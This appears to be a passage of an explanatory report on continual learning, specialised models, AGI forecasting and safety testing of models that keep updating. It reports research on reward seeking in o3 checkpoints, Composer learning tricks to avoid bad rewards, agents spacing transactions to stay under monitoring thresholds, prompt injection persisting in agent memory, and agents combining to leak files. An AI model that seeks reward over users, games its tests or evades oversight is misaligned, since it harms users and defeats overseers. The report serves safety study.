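Some kinds of learning need bigger adapters. In Öncel and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.2 3B, the score on recent events was 0.484 before the update and 0.540 after training all the weights. Adapters of rank 128 and 256 reached 0.525 and 0.534. At rank 128, each adapter in the illustration would take up about 3 gigabytes, raising the total to about 300 gigabytes, still far less than 6,400. Although adapters save memory, they don't make learning from each user much faster. Training them took about as long as training the full model, because every example still had to pass through all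 the frozen weights.

Baseten predicts that there will eventually be thousands or millions of specialised models, because updating a model costs more the more it knows. A model that handles only insurance claims, for example, has few other abilities to damage. The reasoning is plausible, but Baseten gives no measurements of how the cost grows, and it sells the infrastructure needed to run so many models. A specialist with its own full set of weights also needs enough simultaneous users to be cheap to run, because the chip has to read all the weights even for a single request.

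### Calling several models

Specialised models can be much cheaper to run than general ones. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports an average cost per task of $0.44 for Composer 2.5 and $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer scored 63.2% and Opus 64.8%. Part of the cost difference comes from the companies' prices and from how long each model reasons, so it doesn't measure the effect of specialisation alone.

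A team loses some of this advantage when several models read the same material. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that input accounts for about 70% of the cost of AI coding agents. The total cost would be ten times higher if companies didn't store and reuse the results of processing earlier text. One model generally can't use another's stored results.

Suppose a coding task has five steps, each of which uses the same 100,000 tokens of context and produces a 2,000-token answer. At Opus 4.7's prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the first step costs $0.55. If reusing stored context costs a tenth of the normal input price, each later step costs $0.10, and the whole task costs $0.95. If a different model with the same prices handled each step, each would have to process the context from the beginning, and the task would cost $2.75. An orchestrator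 can reduce this cost by sending each model only the part of the context it needs.

For a popular service, running a second model can easily use more computation than updating saves. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token, a third as many as training. A second model the same size as the illustrative one would therefore use as much computation as the original training run after processing 60 trillion tokens. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day and sent all of them to both models would reach that total in two months. If it used the second model for only one request in ten, it would take 20 months.

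## What such systems would change for forecasts and safety

Forecasting and safety testing both need a system that stays the same long enough to measure. Forecasters usually try to predict when a system will reach AGI, but a network of specialists might not reach it on any clear date. Safety testers usually examine a model before its release, and they might never have a finished version to examine if the model keeps learning.

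### AGI without a clear date

A developer can use standard tests to check whether a single model has reached AGI. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI, whose general ability comes from many agents working together, may not arrive at one identifiable moment. Its abilities could build up slowly as people connect more agents, or jump when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator if agents could find and use one another's skills.

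According to Tomašev and colleagues, the main sign of a patchwork AGI is a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents manage, and how often new partnerships produce new kinds of ability. They could also map which agents communicate and look for a stable, tightly connected cluster, which the researchers call an "intelligence core".

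This would be hard in practice. Operators delete, copy and restart agents, and agents can create helpers, so a cluster might keep changing its appearance. Agents might also learn to stay just below a known threshold, for example by spacing out their transactions. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some thresholds secret.

The main sign compares the network with its members, so it would also miss a network whose members were already general. A higher test score is not enough either. Fugu Ultra often outscored its members, but it may not have solved anything that all of them would have failed.

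Productivity figures could also mislead forecasters. When companies adopted electricity and computers, they first spent heavily on reorganising their work, so measured productivity fell before it rose. A network of agents could therefore become much more capable while these figures showed little benefit.

Forecasters who agreed on all the facts might still give different dates for AGI. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 2028 a network could do 90% of the tasks people routinely perform, and that in 2031 it could do 99%. One forecaster might date AGI to 2028 and another to 2031.

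### Copies that pool what they learn

A system whose copies learn on the job might instead improve suddenly. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagined copies of one model doing different jobs throughout the economy and combining what they learned, so that one AI would in effect learn every job at once. He thought it might quickly become a superintelligence, far more capable than people, without further progress in algorithms.

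A developer could pool what the copies learn by collecting either records of their experience or the changes to their weights. Cursor collects experience when it trains Composer on many users' interactions. A developer doing this for many different jobs would need permission to use the records and a way to tell which work had gone well. It would also have to separate general lessons from facts about one workplace.

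Collecting only the weight changes would avoid moving the records, but merging becomes harder as the copies diverge. Suppose 1,000 copies each learn something different. Averaging their changes shrinks each one to a thousandth of its size. Adding them keeps each change in full, but the damage to older abilities also adds up, fastest if the changes point in the same direction. The developer would then have to send the merged weights to every copy without erasing what each knew about its own job.

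Patel himself later argued that the first company to make continual learning work would not gain a runaway lead. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he suggested that the first 1,000 copies working as consultants would learn a great deal, but that the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. For example, if a situation arises in one deployment in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 copies will meet it, and 10,000 copies are almost certain to. After that, extra copies help only with rarer situations. He also expected companies to release weak versions first, which competitors would soon imitate and improve.

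The amount of computation needed for learning could also slow the rise in AI abilities. In a comment on the June essay, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon. If a model could learn as efficiently as a person, one such run would be worth more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt therefore thought that matching the best human learners with a similar amount of computation would lead to vastly superhuman AI almost immediately. A slower rise would mean that models still needed more examples than people, or more computation per example.

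Cursor's pooled updates to Composer have brought modest gains so far. These updates covered only programming and used ordinary reinforcement learning, so they don't show what a much more efficient learner could do.

### What the 2027 forecast assumes

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost all tasks before 2028.

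Their most important evidence is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up. The methods they summarise extrapolate metrics such as the share of research tasks AI can do and how much it speeds up researchers' work. None of these metrics shows how well a model learns a job after release.

The group's computer model assumes that developers have to train an AI model before they can benefit from improvements in software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added this assumption in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The change made extremely fast progress less likely, and the November forecast uses the same computer model. Piecemeal updating might shorten the delay from training, but an improvement such as a new network design could still require a full training run.

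In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, companies add a round of fine-tuning every week and later every day, using more and more data from real jobs, according to a co-author's comment on Patel's June essay. AI in the scenario can speed up research before it can learn like a person, and by the middle of 2027 that faster research has produced a better method that solves continual learning.

Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR studied only the automation of AI research. An AI might become an excellent AI researcher and still lack the data to outperform experts in other fields. Copies of the AI working in hospitals or law firms could collect that data, so continual learning may matter more for the later step of outperforming those experts than for automating AI research.

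Patel's forecast has also changed. In June 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. By November 2026, he expected superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). He still thinks current models are less productive at work because they learn poorly.

### Safety tests on a changing model

Continual learning would also make safety tests harder to interpret. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that machine learning students are taught that mixing training and testing is "almost a sin". A model trained on the exam questions can score well without being able to answer new ones. Developers therefore finish training a model before they test it on fresh questions, but a model that learns after release never finishes training. Choi warned that earlier safety tests "may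 not be valid anymore", according to Transformer.

A test result applies to the weights that the testers examined, so after an update they need a reason to think the relevant behaviour hasn't changed. If conversations from the tests enter the training data, the model might also learn to pass those tests without becoming safer.

Repeating every test after each update could be very expensive. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one case in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A model that changed every five hours would need more than 50 million trials a year. If a full evaluation took two weeks, the model would have changed about 67 times before the results arrived. The developer could run a short check after each update and a full evaluation less often, but the short check might miss rare and serious failures.

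### How further training alters dispositions

Further training can change a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. Models can lose some of the effects of their safety training as they learn other skills, and Composer learned tricks for avoiding bad rewards.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied whether reinforcement learning teaches models to seek reward from the grader that scores their answers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions followed the grader more often.

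The run included no safety training, so a released model might behave differently. The versions had also been trained by the developer rather than on the job. But systems like Composer turn users' reactions into rewards, so they could develop a similar tendency to pursue the reward at the user's expense.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) describes mathematically how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many situations, such as seeking reward.

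If this is right, the varied training that Amodei expects to help models with tasks they haven't trained on could also spread a habit of pleasing the grader. A central model trained on the pooled experience of thousands of jobs would be particularly at risk. Narrow specialists might be less at risk, although each could still learn tricks that worked in its own job, as Composer did.

An update could also weaken a safety rule indirectly, by changing how the model interprets the words in it. Suppose a developer trains a model not to deceive people and later updates it on thousands of sales conversations. The model might come to treat misleading claims as ordinary persuasion. It would then help with some deceptive requests, even though it still refused any that it recognised as deceptive.

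### Fixed weights and changing memories

Amodei has suggested that developers might avoid these problems by doing without continual learning. He told the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that today's agents are easier to keep aligned with human values because their weights are fixed. He said continual learning would bring new alignment problems and might not be necessary. He was sceptical about international agreements on AI, but thought one that ruled out a particular path at least wasn't "dead on arrival".

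Such an agreement would have to define continual learning, including whether the term covers Composer, which is updated every five hours, or a model retrained every month. The agreement could also have a serious downside if Patel is right that models can't learn some skills from notes.

Fixed weights wouldn't guarantee fixed behaviour either, because a model's response also depends on the text in its context window. Suppose the home robot's owner tells it to stop asking before it moves a plant. The robot writes down "don't ask before moving things". Months later, it retrieves the note and drags a heavy bookcase across the room without asking. The developer tested the robot with the same weights but without that note.

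Memory can preserve a bad conclusion for a long time, as the database agent's outdated note about prices did. Tomašev and colleagues describe another risk, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or shared database for an agent to retrieve and follow. If the agent saved those instructions in its memory, they could affect later sessions, and other agents too if the memory were shared.

Storing what a model learns as text would probably make the model easier to inspect, although its behaviour would still change. People can read a written note and delete it, which they can't easily do with a change spread across billions of weights. Developers can also test a model with realistic memories loaded.

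### Modules that developers can switch off

Separate modules could make some safety problems easier to manage. For example, a developer might want to give vaccine researchers a model that knows virology without giving everyone else that knowledge. The most reliable way is to train a second model without the virology data, but the cost rises with each combination of subjects that needs its own model.

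*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM that takes less compute. It adds several small modules to a network's feedforward layers, one for each sensitive subject. Each layer sums the outputs of its active modules, much as a mixture of experts does, but the developer, not a router, chooses which modules are active. The main module, called the core, is always on.

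When GRAM trains on virology text, the core and the virology module are both on. The module always learns from the text, but the shared weights learn from it only part of the time (half in the main experiment), so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. During training on general text, GRAM occasionally turns on a random module so that the core works well with or without it.

The main experiment trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general material and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM nearly matched five separate models trained on different selections of the data, using a fifth of the computation.

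The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about half a million tokens from the removed subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as models that had never seen the subject. With a method that tries to erase knowledge after training, the extra training brought most of the knowledge back.

Developers don't always know which documents contain sensitive material, so the researchers repeated the test with labels on only half the data. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on the removed subjects equally well. Lower scores mean better removal, but even a model that has never seen a subject can predict some of the text from its general knowledge of language. GRAM scored 0.60, while filtering the data and using separate adapters both scored 0.85. GRAM probably did better because its modules had already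 begun to specialise and absorbed much of the unlabelled material too.

GRAM's performance stayed about the same when all four modules were on, whereas adding four LoRA adapters together made the model worse in every subject. Because each module can be turned on or off separately, one training run can provide 16 combinations of subjects.

This is good evidence that developers can withhold some knowledge without training a separate model for each group of users. But Roland and colleagues tested models with at most 5 billion weights, mostly measured how well they predicted text, and didn't post-train them. A determined attacker could use far more data to restore a model's knowledge of a withheld subject. Some dangerous knowledge may also overlap too much with useful knowledge for any method to separate them.

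The experiments don't show that a developer could safely keep updating the modules, because all the data was available from the start. If continual updating did work, testers could concentrate on the module that had changed, but they would still have to check how it behaved with the others. Twenty modules would form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations.

### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

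Suppose one agent can read a company's private files but can't send anything outside the company, while another can send email but can't read the files. Each might pass its own safety test. If the first agent summarised a file for the second, which then emailed the summary to a customer, the system would leak information that neither agent could leak alone. Tomašev and colleagues propose barriers between groups of agents, which would force requests like this through a monitored gateway.

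Agents can also cause harm without communicating directly. For example, pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by reacting to one another's prices. Testing each algorithm alone might not reveal this, because it depends on how the others respond.

It may then be hard to say who is responsible, which Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands". One company might have built the agent that read the file, another the agent that sent the email, and a third the orchestrator that connected them. Bing Liu told Transformer that systems with several parts learning at once can be hard to control, because "you don't really know who's making the mistakes". An investigator might have to work out which version of each part was running at the time.

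Tomašev and colleagues compare this with company law, which can hold a firm liable without first deciding which employee was at fault. They want every agent to have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and they want secure records that let investigators trace a decision through the network.

They also argue that many agents might be easier to govern than one powerful model, because overseers could watch the messages and transactions between agents, which are easier to inspect than the workings of a single network. This advantage applies mainly to separate models that exchange text, because experts joined inside one network exchange lists of numbers, which are much harder to interpret.

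Their proposal combines several layers of protection, and they acknowledge that it works best if the layers don't all fail in the same way. For example, if four safeguards each missed one harmful action in ten (an invented figure) and their mistakes were independent, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. One in ten would still get through if the safeguards were copies of the same model and made the same mistakes.

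Overseers would also need a way to stop the whole system. Switching off one agent doesn't stop work it has passed to others, so the system would have to keep track of every delegated task. Many of the protections Tomašev and colleagues propose, including reliable ways to interrupt a whole network, still need development.
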